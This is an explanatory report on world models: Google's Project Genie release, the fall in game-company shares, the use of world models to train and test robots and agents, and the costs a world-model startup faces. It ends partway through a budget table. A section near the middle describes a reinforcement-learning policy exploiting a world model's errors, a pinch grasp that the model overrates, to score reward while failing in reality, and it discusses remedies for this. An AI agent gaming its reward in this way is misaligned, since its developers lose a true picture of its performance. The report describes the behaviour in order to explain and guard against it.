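Google opened Genie 3 to paying customers on 29 January 2026 through a web app called Project Genie. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced access for adults in the United States who subscribe to Google AI Ultra. VGC's *Google rolls out prototype of Project Genie* gives the subscription price as $250 a month, while Sherwood News (2026) gives $125, probably an introductory rate.

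Project Genie users describe a world and a character, or upload a picture. An image generator draws a preview, which they can edit before entering the world. According to HotHardware's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here*, the controls are the arrow keys, four letter keys and the space bar. Each world lasts 60 seconds. At busy times, users wait in a queue and then get 30 seconds to create their world, according to Google's *Get started with Project Genie*.

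The public got less than Google DeepMind had shown five months earlier. Sessions were shorter, and Rivas and colleagues said promptable events were not yet included. They also warned that characters could be hard to control or slow to respond, and that worlds did not always follow the prompt or real physics. They did not explain the 60-second limit, but cost is a likely reason, because the model has to generate every frame separately for each user.

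Reviewers were more impressed by the technology than by the worlds as games. HotHardware called the technology an impressive achievement and found it much better at keeping track of its surroundings than earlier AI imitations of *Doom* and *Minecraft*. Jay Peters of The Verge used early access to Project Genie to imitate several Nintendo games. Kotaku described one based on *Breath of the Wild* that had a working paraglider. In a later Stepback column, *AI can’t make good video game worlds yet*, Peters called Project Genie an "underwhelming glimpse into what may come".

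3DTested found that the player in an imitation of *Super Mario 64* could move and look around but had nothing to achieve. It also found patches of grass across roads, and the model often forgot what it had already generated. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, by contrast, describes Genie 3 as recalling details when the user returns and sustaining interaction without degrading. Neither source gives a failure rate, but the reviewers' experience suggests that Google DeepMind's description fits only the model's better sessions.

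The release was also part of an effort by Google to gather feedback and training data, according to Bellan (2026) in *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*. Each session could provide a record of which keys a user pressed and what the model generated in response. Such records would show where the model fails and what people want from it, but not how the real world behaves, because the model generated the images. Emulate has no public product that could collect similar data.

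On 19 May, Google extended Project Genie to AI Ultra subscribers worldwide and added real places from its Street View photographs (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*). Genie 4 followed in October, after the founders had left.

### Why did game companies' shares fall?

Shares in companies that make games or game-building tools fell the day after Project Genie's release. Kachwala (2026) reported the afternoon falls for Reuters in *Videogame stocks slide on Google’s AI model*, and Peters gave the changes at the close in *Video Game Stocks Fall After Google Announces AI World-Generation Tool*.

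| Company | Main business | Afternoon of 30 January | Close on 30 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-Two Interactive | publishes games such as *Grand Theft Auto* | −10% | −7.9% |
| Roblox | runs a platform where users make and play games | more than −12% | −13.2% |
| Unity Software | sells a game engine | −21% | −24.2% |

Shares in other game companies also fell. Quinn's *Gaming Stocks Slide After Google Unveils AI World Builder* reported a fall of 8% at the Polish studio CD Projekt, and Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) reported a fall of about 8.7% at Nintendo.

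It makes sense that Unity fell furthest, because it sells a game engine, the software that calculates gravity, lighting, sound and collisions so that developers don't have to program them from scratch. Genie produces images of gravity, lighting and collisions, but no sound, with "no game engine running in the background", according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*. If world models became good enough for finished games, some developers might no longer need to pay for an engine. The stockbroker XTB argued in *Gaming companies with huge discounts* (2026) that the technology threatened the core of what Unity, Roblox and Take-Two offer.

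Costs were another reason for concern. Kachwala notes that some major games take five to seven years and hundreds of millions of dollars to make, and that Project Genie could reduce both. Cheaper production would save Take-Two money, but also let smaller rivals build the large, detailed worlds that few companies can afford today. Joost van Dreunen, who teaches the business of games at New York University, told Reuters that the real change would come when AI design produced experiences of its own instead of speeding up existing work.

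The fall in share prices could have been reasonable even if no investor believed Project Genie could already replace a game, because a share price reflects profits expected over many years. If investors had come to see a 20% chance that world models would eventually make a company worthless, and expected no effect otherwise, a 20% fall would have been justified.

The timing weakens this defence, because Google DeepMind had already shown Genie 3 in August and the version released in January could do less. Investors did learn that Google was willing to offer it to customers, and could see ordinary users' results, but those results included 60-second worlds with no goals. Dylan Becker, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, called the concerns "overblown", and Robert Coolbrith of Evercore ISI took a similar view, according to Nintendo Life.

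Take-Two's chief executive, Strauss Zelnick, told The Game Business in *Take-Two CEO* that Project Genie was an opportunity for the company, which he said had always relied on machine learning. He had an interest in reassuring shareholders. The Motley Fool's *Take-Two (TTWO) Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from 3 February, puts third-quarter net bookings, roughly the value of what the company sold, at $1.76 billion, well above the company's forecast. Those sales came before Project Genie's release, so they don't show how world models will affect the company later.

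Share prices did not recover quickly despite good results. The Game Business put Take-Two's loss since that Friday at 12%, more than on the first day. Some weeks after the release, Sherwood News described repeated falls across the industry and compared them with sell-offs in business software, financial data and trucking after announcements of AI tools for those fields. It also cited the high price of memory chips, which hurts hardware makers. Nintendo sells consoles, so Project Genie may explain only part of its fall. The link to Project Genie is clearer for Unity, which sells software and lost almost a quarter of its value in a day, but even that fall reflects investors' fears about future world models more than anything Genie 3 could do at the time.

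## Can world models train and test robots and other agents?

Developers can use a world model to train an agent or to test it. In training, the agent tries out actions in the model and changes its behaviour based on the results, while in testing its behaviour stays fixed and developers estimate how well it would do in reality. Both uses are attractive in robotics, where real trials take up staff time, wear out machines and can injure people. By late 2026, several research groups had trained robots in world models and measured improvements on real machines. Success rates estimated in world models also often tracked the real ones. But most of this evidence comes from short tabletop tasks in models adapted to particular robots, and there is much less evidence about general models like Genie.

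### How an agent practises in a world model

An agent's policy is the part that chooses its actions, usually a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction as input. The simplest way to train a policy is imitation, in which people operate the robot by remote control and the policy learns to copy their recorded actions. But skilled operators rarely make serious mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one.

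Reinforcement learning lets the policy make its own mistakes. It attempts a task many times, and a program makes the actions that led to success more likely. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, did this inside a world model as follows:

1. The policy receives a starting picture and an instruction, such as "open the drawer".
2. It chooses movements, and the world model generates what the robot's camera would see, for up to 40 steps.
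3. A separate AI model, GPT-4o, looks at the generated video and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. The program repeats this until it has eight attempts from the same start, and compares each attempt with the group.
5. It makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in the others less likely.

The comparison in step 4 uses this formula:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

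If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each success has an advantage of 1.62 and each failure −0.54. If all eight fail, their scores are the same, and the program discards the group. The policy therefore has to succeed occasionally before practice can improve it.

A conventional simulator allows the same kind of practice, but someone has to build each scene and set every object's weight, shape and friction, while a world model needs only a starting picture.

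### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamond

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested this kind of practice in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. The agent, Dreamer 4, had to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported that an earlier Dreamer agent had found diamonds without any human examples, but that agent learned by playing the real game for up to 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 could not play the real game during training and had only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. Robot developers face a similar restriction, because a half-trained robot could do a lot of damage in a kitchen.

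Training had three phases. A world model first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model by reinforcement learning.

Hafner and colleagues then had the agent play 1,000 one-hour games in new worlds. It found a diamond in about seven (0.7%) and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine one, in 29%. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model, with its general knowledge of pictures and text, but only imitated the recordings made the pickaxe in 11%. The most informative comparison is with Dreamer 4 before it practised in the world model. Practice made it faster in the real game and raised its success rate there, with larger gains at harder stages.

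Dreamer 4's world model was also more accurate than earlier ones. A person tried 16 tasks inside each model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14 in Dreamer 4's but only 5 in the best earlier model, a large version of Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often generated large structures the player hadn't built. An agent learning to build walls in Oasis might therefore learn to place a few blocks and wait for the rest to appear.

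When the world model was trained on all the Minecraft video but had the players' key presses for only 100 hours of it, it got 85% of the benefit of having all the key presses on one measure of picture accuracy, and 100% on another. A robotics company short of recorded actions might therefore need them for only a small part of its video. Minecraft is an easier case than a kitchen, however, because its rules are the same everywhere and its world consists of blocks.

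### SIMA 2 in Genie 3's worlds

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games through a virtual keyboard and mouse. Its developers built it by training a Gemini model on ordinary video games. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes two tests in worlds generated by Genie 3. In the first, the agent found its way to landmarks in realistic towns and landscapes that were unlike anything in its training games. The developers did not measure how often it succeeded.

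In the second test, SIMA 2 practised tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had not practised in those scenes.

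Parker-Holder and his colleagues first conceived Genie for a purpose close to this, but the evidence is weaker than for Dreamer 4. SIMA 2 practised and was tested in worlds generated by Genie 3, so some of its improvement may be adaptation to that model's peculiarities. Most of the tasks were also mainly navigation. According to Hafner and colleagues, Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and a single general "interact" button. An agent could learn to walk to a cup in such a world, but probably not how to pick it up.

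### Does the practice help a real robot?

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when an agent trained in simulation is used in the real world. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) attributes it to differences in appearance and physics. A world model trained on real video should reduce the difference in appearance. Its physics could be better or worse than a conventional simulator's, because it has learned how objects move from examples instead of calculating their motion. Video also doesn't record touch or force, which matter when a robot handles an object, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* suggests adding data on both.

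Sharma and colleagues tested the three policies in the table on a real robot arm, and each policy attempted each task 50 times. All three began with the same imitation training. One then practised in a conventional simulator and another in a world model, while the third had no further training.

| Task | Imitation only | Practice in a conventional simulator | Practice in a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
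| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the aubergine in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the aubergine in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 45% | 67.5% |

The conventional simulator had an advantage because it included digital copies of the test scenes, while the practice in the world model did not include the test tasks. The world model still gave better results on three of the four tasks. A difference in scoring may explain some of the gap, because the policy almost never completed most tasks in the conventional simulator and the researchers had to give it partial credit there.

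The same team also tried training the policy for one specific place. Practice in the world model, starting from a single picture of the test drawer, raised the policy's success rate at closing it from 62% to 100%, but the policy generally became worse at other tasks. Such training would be more useful for a factory robot that does one job than for a household robot that does many.

Later work also found gains on real robots. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), *Physical Canvas* (2026) and *GroundedDream* (2026) each report averages over four tasks. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) also covers four tasks, including stacking cups.

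| Source | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 43.4% | 75.1% |
| *Physical Canvas*, stronger of two policies | 59.1% | 70.8% |
| *GroundedDream* | not given here | 20 percentage points higher |
| *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, cup stacking | 48% | 68% |

The robots and tasks differ, so the table cannot show which method is best. Some samples are also small. Cup stacking had 25 trials per policy, so the new world model's lead over an existing one, 68% to 56%, amounts to three trials. Even after practice, the weaker policy in *Physical Canvas* never succeeded at two of its four tasks, perhaps because it had no successes to learn from.

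Three of these papers compared practice in a better and a worse world model, and in all three, robots performed better after practicing in the better one. In *GroundedDream*, robots gained 20 points with the improved model, compared with 8 with a less accurate one. In *Physical Canvas*, the difference was only about 3 points. Accuracy therefore matters in practice, but even flawed world models have helped real robots.

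### Can a world model predict how well a robot will do?

Developers often have several versions of a policy and want to know which is best. Google DeepMind's robotics team tried to find out without using the robots in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team adapted the company's video generator, Veo 2, to take a robot's planned movements as input and generate the views from its four cameras together. The team then used it to test eight policies for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag, across 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

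The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. Both can be true because the team measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. A simulator that predicted exactly half of every policy's real success rate would score 1. A company could use it to choose a policy, but not to judge whether that policy was good enough to sell.

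The team also tested its best policy in unfamiliar conditions. It used an image editor to change the background, add soft toys as distractions or introduce an object the policy had not handled before, then built similar scenes in reality. The simulator correctly predicted that toys would do the least harm and new objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, which is encouraging, but a high correlation can easily arise by chance with only a few conditions to compare. The videos also suggested a reason for the policy's failures, as it reached for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

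Simulated tests could be most valuable for dangerous behaviour, because testing it in the real world could injure someone. The team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. A second AI model kept only those in which recognising the danger required both the picture and the instruction. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the team repeated these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

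A test like this can reveal dangers but can't certify that a robot is safe. The team did not measure how many dangerous behaviours the simulator missed. It also reported that contact with small objects was still difficult to simulate, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The eight-second limit excludes any danger that takes longer to develop.

### Why the results of such tests differ so much

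Other groups have reported correlations from almost perfect to negative. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *WoVR+* (2026) found very close agreement with real robots, while *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) found much weaker agreement. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models, comparing them with a conventional simulator rather than the real world in their main experiment.

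| Source | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 runs each, recorded actions | 0.98 |
| *WoVR+* | 2 policies on 3 tasks, 120 runs for each pair | 0.97 |
| *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* | 7 policies, 15 runs each, recorded actions | 0.61 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 policies compared within each of 20 tasks, 7 world models | −0.31 to 0.60 |

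Part of the difference comes from the tests themselves. With recorded actions, the world model only has to show the result of movements that a robot has already made. In a full test, the policy reacts to the generated pictures, so a mistake in one picture can lead to a wrong movement and then to further mistakes. Policies that differ greatly are also easier to rank. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a world model that ranked eight policies in the right order, but their success rates ranged from 29% to 85%. Another model in the same test underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. Developers usually have to choose among their best candidates, so errors of this size could easily lead to the wrong choice.

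An overall success rate can also hide important errors. In the trials in *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models*, the new model showed success in only a third of the cases where the real robot had succeeded, and an existing model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, showed it in none. Zhang and colleagues found that world models often showed the wrong kind of failure. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of its runs and failed to place it in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%, which would have led the policy's developers to work on placing when grasping was the bigger problem.

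The models also underestimated how sensitive policies are to small changes. One policy always succeeded in adjusting a bottle at one angle and always failed when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four of the seven world models predicted that the policy would do better after the turn, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. The models understated the effect of the change in 95% of 420 such comparisons.

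Random variation doesn't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues ran the conventional simulator twice, the success rates from the two runs correlated at 0.94, compared with 0.60 for the best world model. Their study seems a better guide to the difficult cases than the near-perfect correlations reported elsewhere. World models can already separate good policies from bad ones, but they are much less reliable at finding the conditions in which a good policy fails.

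### How Waymo uses Genie 3

In February, Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, presented the Waymo World Model, an adaptation of Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). It is the clearest example so far of a company using the earlier work of Emulate's founders. Waymo thanks all three of them, among many others, for discussions and insights.

Waymo's cars measure distances with lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Genie 3 generates only ordinary pictures, so Waymo trained the adapted model further to produce matching lidar data. Engineers can change how the car drives in a simulation, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can move other road users, alter the roads and traffic lights, or describe a change in words, such as fog or nightfall. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into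 a simulation.

According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry learn only from a company's own driving records. Waymo's cars had driven almost 200 million miles without a human driver, but tornadoes and elephants are rare even over that distance. Genie 3 had learned from a much wider range of video, so the model adapted from it could generate both.

This is a strong argument for general world models, but they are hardest to check in the rare situations where they would be most useful. A company has thousands of real left turns to compare with a simulated one, but hardly any real encounters with elephants. Waymo published videos but no measurements of accuracy, and it did not say how much the new model had improved its cars. It mentions billions of miles of simulated driving, but does not attribute them to the new model.

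### Does realistic video mean correct physics?

A video can look convincing and still be physically wrong. Physics-IQ, a widely used test, measures this with films of real experiments such as falling dominoes. As *GEOPHYS* (2026) explains, it has 66 scenes filmed from three angles. A video model sees the first three seconds of a scene, or only the last frame of that opening, and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on how closely the generated clip matches the real film in where, when and how much things move. The experimenters filmed every scene twice, and the difference between the two takes defines a score of 100%, so a model isn't penalized for details that vary by chance between real takes.

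*PhysicsMind* (2026) sums up the original Physics-IQ finding as visual realism not implying physical understanding. Individual scores deserve some caution, however, because the ranking of six video models changed considerably after Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the test and refined 58% of its samples in *Physics-IQ Verified*. The agreement between the old and new rankings was 0.46, on a scale where 1 means identical, which corresponds to about four of the 15 possible pairs of models changing places.

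Newer tests measure physics more directly. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) extracts positions and angles from generated videos in 40 tasks and checks whether they obey the relevant law. It found that eight video models could produce smooth, coherent video and still do worse on these explicit tests, and that results varied widely between areas of physics. *PhyGround* (2026) uses human judges and scores 13 physical laws separately, since a single average could hide that a model handles collisions well but liquids badly. These tests mostly cover video generators that take no actions, so they are only indirect evidence about world models for robots.

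*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) questions whether a model that predicts accurately has learned the underlying physics. A model can predict a planet's next position from patterns in the orbits it has seen, without learning the law of gravity. To check for this, the researchers trained a model further on many small sets of new data and examined whether what it learned each time was consistent with the law. Models trained on orbits predicted them well but failed this test. If world models for robots are similar, they may be accurate in familiar kitchens but unreliable in situations that require an understanding of physics.

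The usual reply is that a simulator can be useful without being exact. An agent uses the model to choose between actions, so the model's predictions only need to rank the better action higher. The robot results above support this, because the policies worked on a real arm even though Sharma and colleagues noted visible flaws in their generated videos. But reinforcement learning searches for whatever behavior earns the highest reward in the model, and exploiting one of the model's errors can be the easiest way to earn it.

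### How an agent can exploit an error

Suppose a robot can pick up a cup with a careful grip around the body or a quick pinch at the rim. The careful grip works 80% of the time in reality, and the world model predicts 78%. The pinch works only 20% of the time because the cup usually slips, but the model often shows the cup staying in the gripper and predicts 90%. These figures are invented, but *DreamTrue* (2026) found this kind of error in existing world models, which showed some failed grasps as successes. A line fitted to the results implies that a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time.

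| | Share of attempts with the pinch | Success in the world model | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 78.6% | 77% |
| After practice | 95% | 89.4% | 23% |
| After practice with the pinch limited to 10% | 10% | 79.2% | 74% |

Before practice, the world model looks very accurate because its estimate is within two points of the truth. The policy rarely uses the pinch, so a test of the model would barely reveal the error. Practice makes the pinch more common because it earns more reward. The robot seems to improve by 11 points in the model, but in reality it goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing.

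A simulator need not be exact, as long as its errors don't make a bad action look better than a good one. If the model put the pinch at 70%, it would still be wrong by 50 points, but the careful grip would look better and practice would favour it. However, practice is a search for actions that score well in the model, so it tends to find the bad ones that the model overrates. *WoVR* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier methods that treated a world model as a drop-in replacement for reality.

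One protection is to keep the policy close to its initial behaviour. Dreamer 4's training penalises the policy for moving away from what the human players did, and *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) also keeps the imagined attempts short so errors have less time to build up. In the last row of the table, a limit on the pinch keeps the real loss to three points, but the same limit would restrict the robot's improvement if the pinch actually worked better.

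A world model trained mostly on successful attempts may learn that attempts usually succeed. To avoid this bias, Hafner and colleagues trained their world model's predictions on an unselected sample of recordings, while selecting successful ones to teach their agent what to do.

The most direct remedy is to try the new behaviour in reality and correct the world model with the results. Ten real attempts with the pinch would produce about two successes instead of the predicted nine. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a system that feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the world model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. Sharma and colleagues corrected their world model with about 100 real attempts per task, and success at closing the drawer then rose to 95%.

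The example also shows why a robot should not be tested in the same world model it practiced in. It would score 89% in the model where it learned the pinch, and the test would not reveal the error. A second world model would help only if it did not share the error, which is uncertain when both have learned from similar video. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that policies may exploit "hallucinated physics" and call for rigorous safety checks before anyone uses them where mistakes are dangerous. World models can reduce the number of real trials a robot needs, but a company selling robots trained this way would still have to pay for some.

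## What would $700 million pay for?

Emulate has not published a budget, but outsiders can estimate its costs from what other companies pay for computing, data and staff. Under the assumptions below, $700 million would last more than six years if the company stayed small, but less than a year if it trained large models on recent chips while serving a million users. In either case, computing would take more than half the money.

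### Computing for training

Most AI companies train their models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and startups usually rent them by the hour. If Emulate spent half of the round, $350 million, on training at $3 per GPU-hour, it would get about 117 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 13,300 GPUs continuously for a year.

Renting an H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, costs roughly three dollars an hour. Newer chips cost far more, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

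| Chip | Price per GPU-hour, 28 November 2026 | GPU-hours for $350 million | GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 119 million | 13,500 |
| H200 | $6.88 | 51 million | 5,800 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 37 million | 4,200 |
| B300 | $10.85 | 32 million | 3,700 |

These are implied prices, and what a customer pays can differ. In October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A budget of $350 million would buy almost 29 million more GPU-hours at the lower price.

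The newest chip may not be the best value for training. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many calculations per second as an H100 at the precision commonly used for training, but at these prices it costs 3.2 times as much. Emulate might still want some B200s for their larger memory, since a world model has to store so much of each user's history.

A common rule of thumb gives an idea of what 117 million GPU-hours could achieve:

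calculations needed ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, the network does about two calculations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to compute how to adjust the parameters. The first Genie's dynamics model had 10.1 billion parameters and was trained on 942 billion tokens, which makes about 5.7 × 10²² calculations. An H100 can do nearly 1,000 trillion a second at best, and perhaps 400 trillion in practice. Repeating that training run would therefore take about 40,000 GPU-hours and cost $120,000.

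A modern model would need much more. A million hours of video, for example, would come to 86 trillion tokens at 24 frames a second and the 1,000 tokens per frame used in the earlier memory example. That is about 90 times as many tokens as the first Genie learned from. The table compares one pass through this video with the first Genie and with Nvidia's first Cosmos world models. Nvidia trained the Cosmos models on 10,000 H100s over three months, according to its 2025 paper on them.

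| Training run | GPU-hours (estimate) | Cost at $3 an hour | Runs that $350 million would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Genie's dynamics model | 40,000 | $120,000 | 2,900 |
| 10 billion parameters, a million hours of video | 3.6 million | $11 million | 32 |
| Nvidia's first Cosmos models | 22 million | $66 million | 5 |
| 100 billion parameters, a million hours of video | 36 million | $108 million | 3 |

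The two estimates for a million hours are probably too low. They leave out the computation needed to compare tokens across a long history and the extra training in which a model practises continuing its own output. They also cover only a successful final run, not the smaller trial models that usually come first, and a new company will make mistakes that an established laboratory has already learned to avoid. Even so, $350 million would be enough for a serious attempt at a large world model, though not for many failed runs at the largest size.

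It is unclear whether chips will get cheaper. B200 rental prices for immediate use rose 28% between May and November, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Prices for 24-month contracts rose only 14%, which suggests that buyers and sellers expected part of the shortage to pass. It may already be passing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks, and brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* say that some startups are quietly trying to get rid of capacity. Even if prices have fallen for several weeks, they could still be well above their May level.

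Emulate is about to sign its first large contract. A two-year commitment would guarantee its chips, but could leave it paying far above the market price later. Some startups reduce this risk by taking money from chip suppliers. Amazon, Nvidia and AMD have all backed the world-model startup Odyssey, whose partnerships with chip companies will offset some of its computing costs, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*. The investors Dina names in Emulate's talks are venture capital firms, so no similar help is known.

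### What does an hour in a generated world cost?

Training is mostly a cost of developing each new model, but inference, or running a finished model, costs money for as long as people use it. In June 2026 Oliver Cameron, Odyssey's chief executive, told the Financial Times that Odyssey's tools cost $2 to $4 per person per hour to use on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, as The Irish Times reported. This excludes training and is the best public figure for a system of this kind, although Cameron has an interest in making the technology look affordable.

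If 100,000 people each used such a system for one hour a week, the 5.2 million hours a year would cost $10 million to $21 million, which Emulate could afford. Serving a million people for five hours a week each would cost $520 million to $1.04 billion a year, which could use up the whole round within months.

At the November prices, $4 covers a bit more than half the rent on an H200 and $2 covers less than a third, so each chip would have to serve about two or three people at once. If Odyssey's costs had risen as fast as B200 rents since May, they would now be about $2.60 to $5.10. Better software may have lowered those costs, and a company on a long contract would not have paid the whole increase.

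Project Genie has a 60-second limit. At Odyssey's rates, a minute costs between 3 and 7 cents, which seems too little to be worth rationing for customers with an expensive subscription. If Google set the limit because of cost, Genie 3 probably costs far more to run than Odyssey's models. Another possible reason is that Google had too few chips to spare.

For games, $2 to $4 an hour is a lot. Someone who buys a game for $70 and plays it for 50 hours pays $1.40 an hour, and the publisher's running costs are small because the game usually runs on the player's own console or computer. A generated world would cost its maker more per hour than this player pays. A subscription of $20 a month would cover only 5 to 10 hours of play, which a keen player can use up in a weekend.

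Customers could instead run the model on their own hardware, as some smaller world models already allow. The company would then have no inference bill, but it would have to accept a smaller model and give up control over copies of it.

Robotics companies may find the price easier to justify, depending on how it compares with the cost of a conventional simulator, which can run many robots at once on one GPU. If a GPU at $3 an hour ran 100 robots, including rendering their camera images, each robot would cost 3 cents an hour, or about a hundredth of the cost of a world model. But an engineer has to build the scene first. If that takes a 40-hour week at $100 an hour, the scene costs $4,000, enough to pay for 1,000 to 2,000 hours in a world model. A conventional simulator is therefore likely to be cheaper for a factory whose robots practise one task millions of times, but a world model is likely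 to be cheaper for a developer who needs thousands of different kitchens for an hour each.

Practice in a world model is also cheap compared with practice on a real robot. At Odyssey's rates, 100,000 eight-second attempts would cost $440 to $890. A real robot would need more than nine days of nonstop work to make as many, even if nobody had to reset the objects between attempts.

Competition could limit what Emulate can charge. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose this year while the price of AI tokens fell, partly because of cheaper open models and partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Those token prices are mainly for language models, but open world models such as LingBot-World 2.0 could also push down prices in Emulate's market, since a customer can run one for the cost of the chips alone.

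### Data and permission to use it

Video with a record of the actions taken in it is scarce because someone has to install recording software beforehand, and companies' existing recordings are often private. General Intuition, an AI company in New York, keeps its game data to train its own models, according to The Next Web.

Worldmodeldata wants to sell such recordings to anyone. It packages the video with the player's inputs and the underlying 3D state, the game's own record of where everything is. Its target is a million hours, which it describes as 25 times the largest existing dataset, implying that the largest has about 40,000 hours. The deadline is the end of 2026 according to The Next Web and UKTN's *Worldmodeldata raises £7m to accelerate gaming data for AI training*, but the end of next year according to Tech.eu's *Worldmodeldata lands £7M to turn gaming data into AI training*. In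 July the company had about ten people, no revenue and no final contracts with customers, so Emulate could not safely count on it. Another supplier, Origin Lab in San Francisco, had agreements with more than 20 game publishers.

None of these companies has published a price, but the cost of making new recordings gives a rough guide. If 10,000 people each played two hours a week, they could record a million hours in a year. Paying them $15 an hour would cost $15 million, plus whatever the game makers charge for permission. Recordings of robots would cost more. If an operator and a robot together cost $50 an hour, a million hours would cost $50 million.

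Emulate may need much less than that, since Dreamer 4's world model got most of the benefit of recorded actions when only about 4% of its video had them. At that ratio, a million hours of video would need 40,000 hours with recorded actions, which players could produce for $600,000. But a model of many games and robots would probably need a larger share.

Getting permission to use recordings of games is a harder problem than paying wages. A game's publisher usually owns the copyright in its pictures, characters and music, and the person who recorded the session may have rights in the recording. Many publishers let fans post videos of their games, but this does not clearly allow an AI company to copy the videos for training. Since 2014, British copyright law has had an exception for copying works to analyse them by computer, but only for non-commercial research.

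The legal position is less clear when a British company trains its models on servers abroad. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court held that the finished image generator was not an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's photographs. In the United States, much depends on whether training counts as "fair use", which needs no permission. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, more than twice what Emulate hopes to raise.

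Cases about photographs and books are only a loose guide to how courts would treat game footage. But the American case suggests that how a company obtains its data can matter as much as how it uses them, which is a good reason to pay for licences. A licence would not remove every risk. Project Genie's early users made worlds that closely resembled Nintendo's games, and an agreement with one publisher would not protect a company whose model generates another publisher's characters.

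### Staff

Odyssey employed 55 people in June, according to The Irish Times. If Emulate hired 60 at an average cost of $500,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, it would spend $30 million a year on them.

Leading researchers can cost far more than this. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Three people on those terms would cost more than Emulate's entire round. Such offers are exceptional and usually consist largely of shares, which Emulate can offer too. At a valuation of $3.7 billion, half a percent of the company would be worth $18.5 million on paper and require no cash. But Meta's shares are easy to sell, while Emulate's might never be worth anything, so a candidate would have to believe in Emulate to see the two offers as similar.

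### How long would the money last?

The two plans below are estimates based on the prices above. In the cheaper plan, Emulate is a research company with a small public product. In the more expensive one, it tries to build a leading model and a popular product at the same time.

| | Cheap plan | Cost a year | Expensive plan | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
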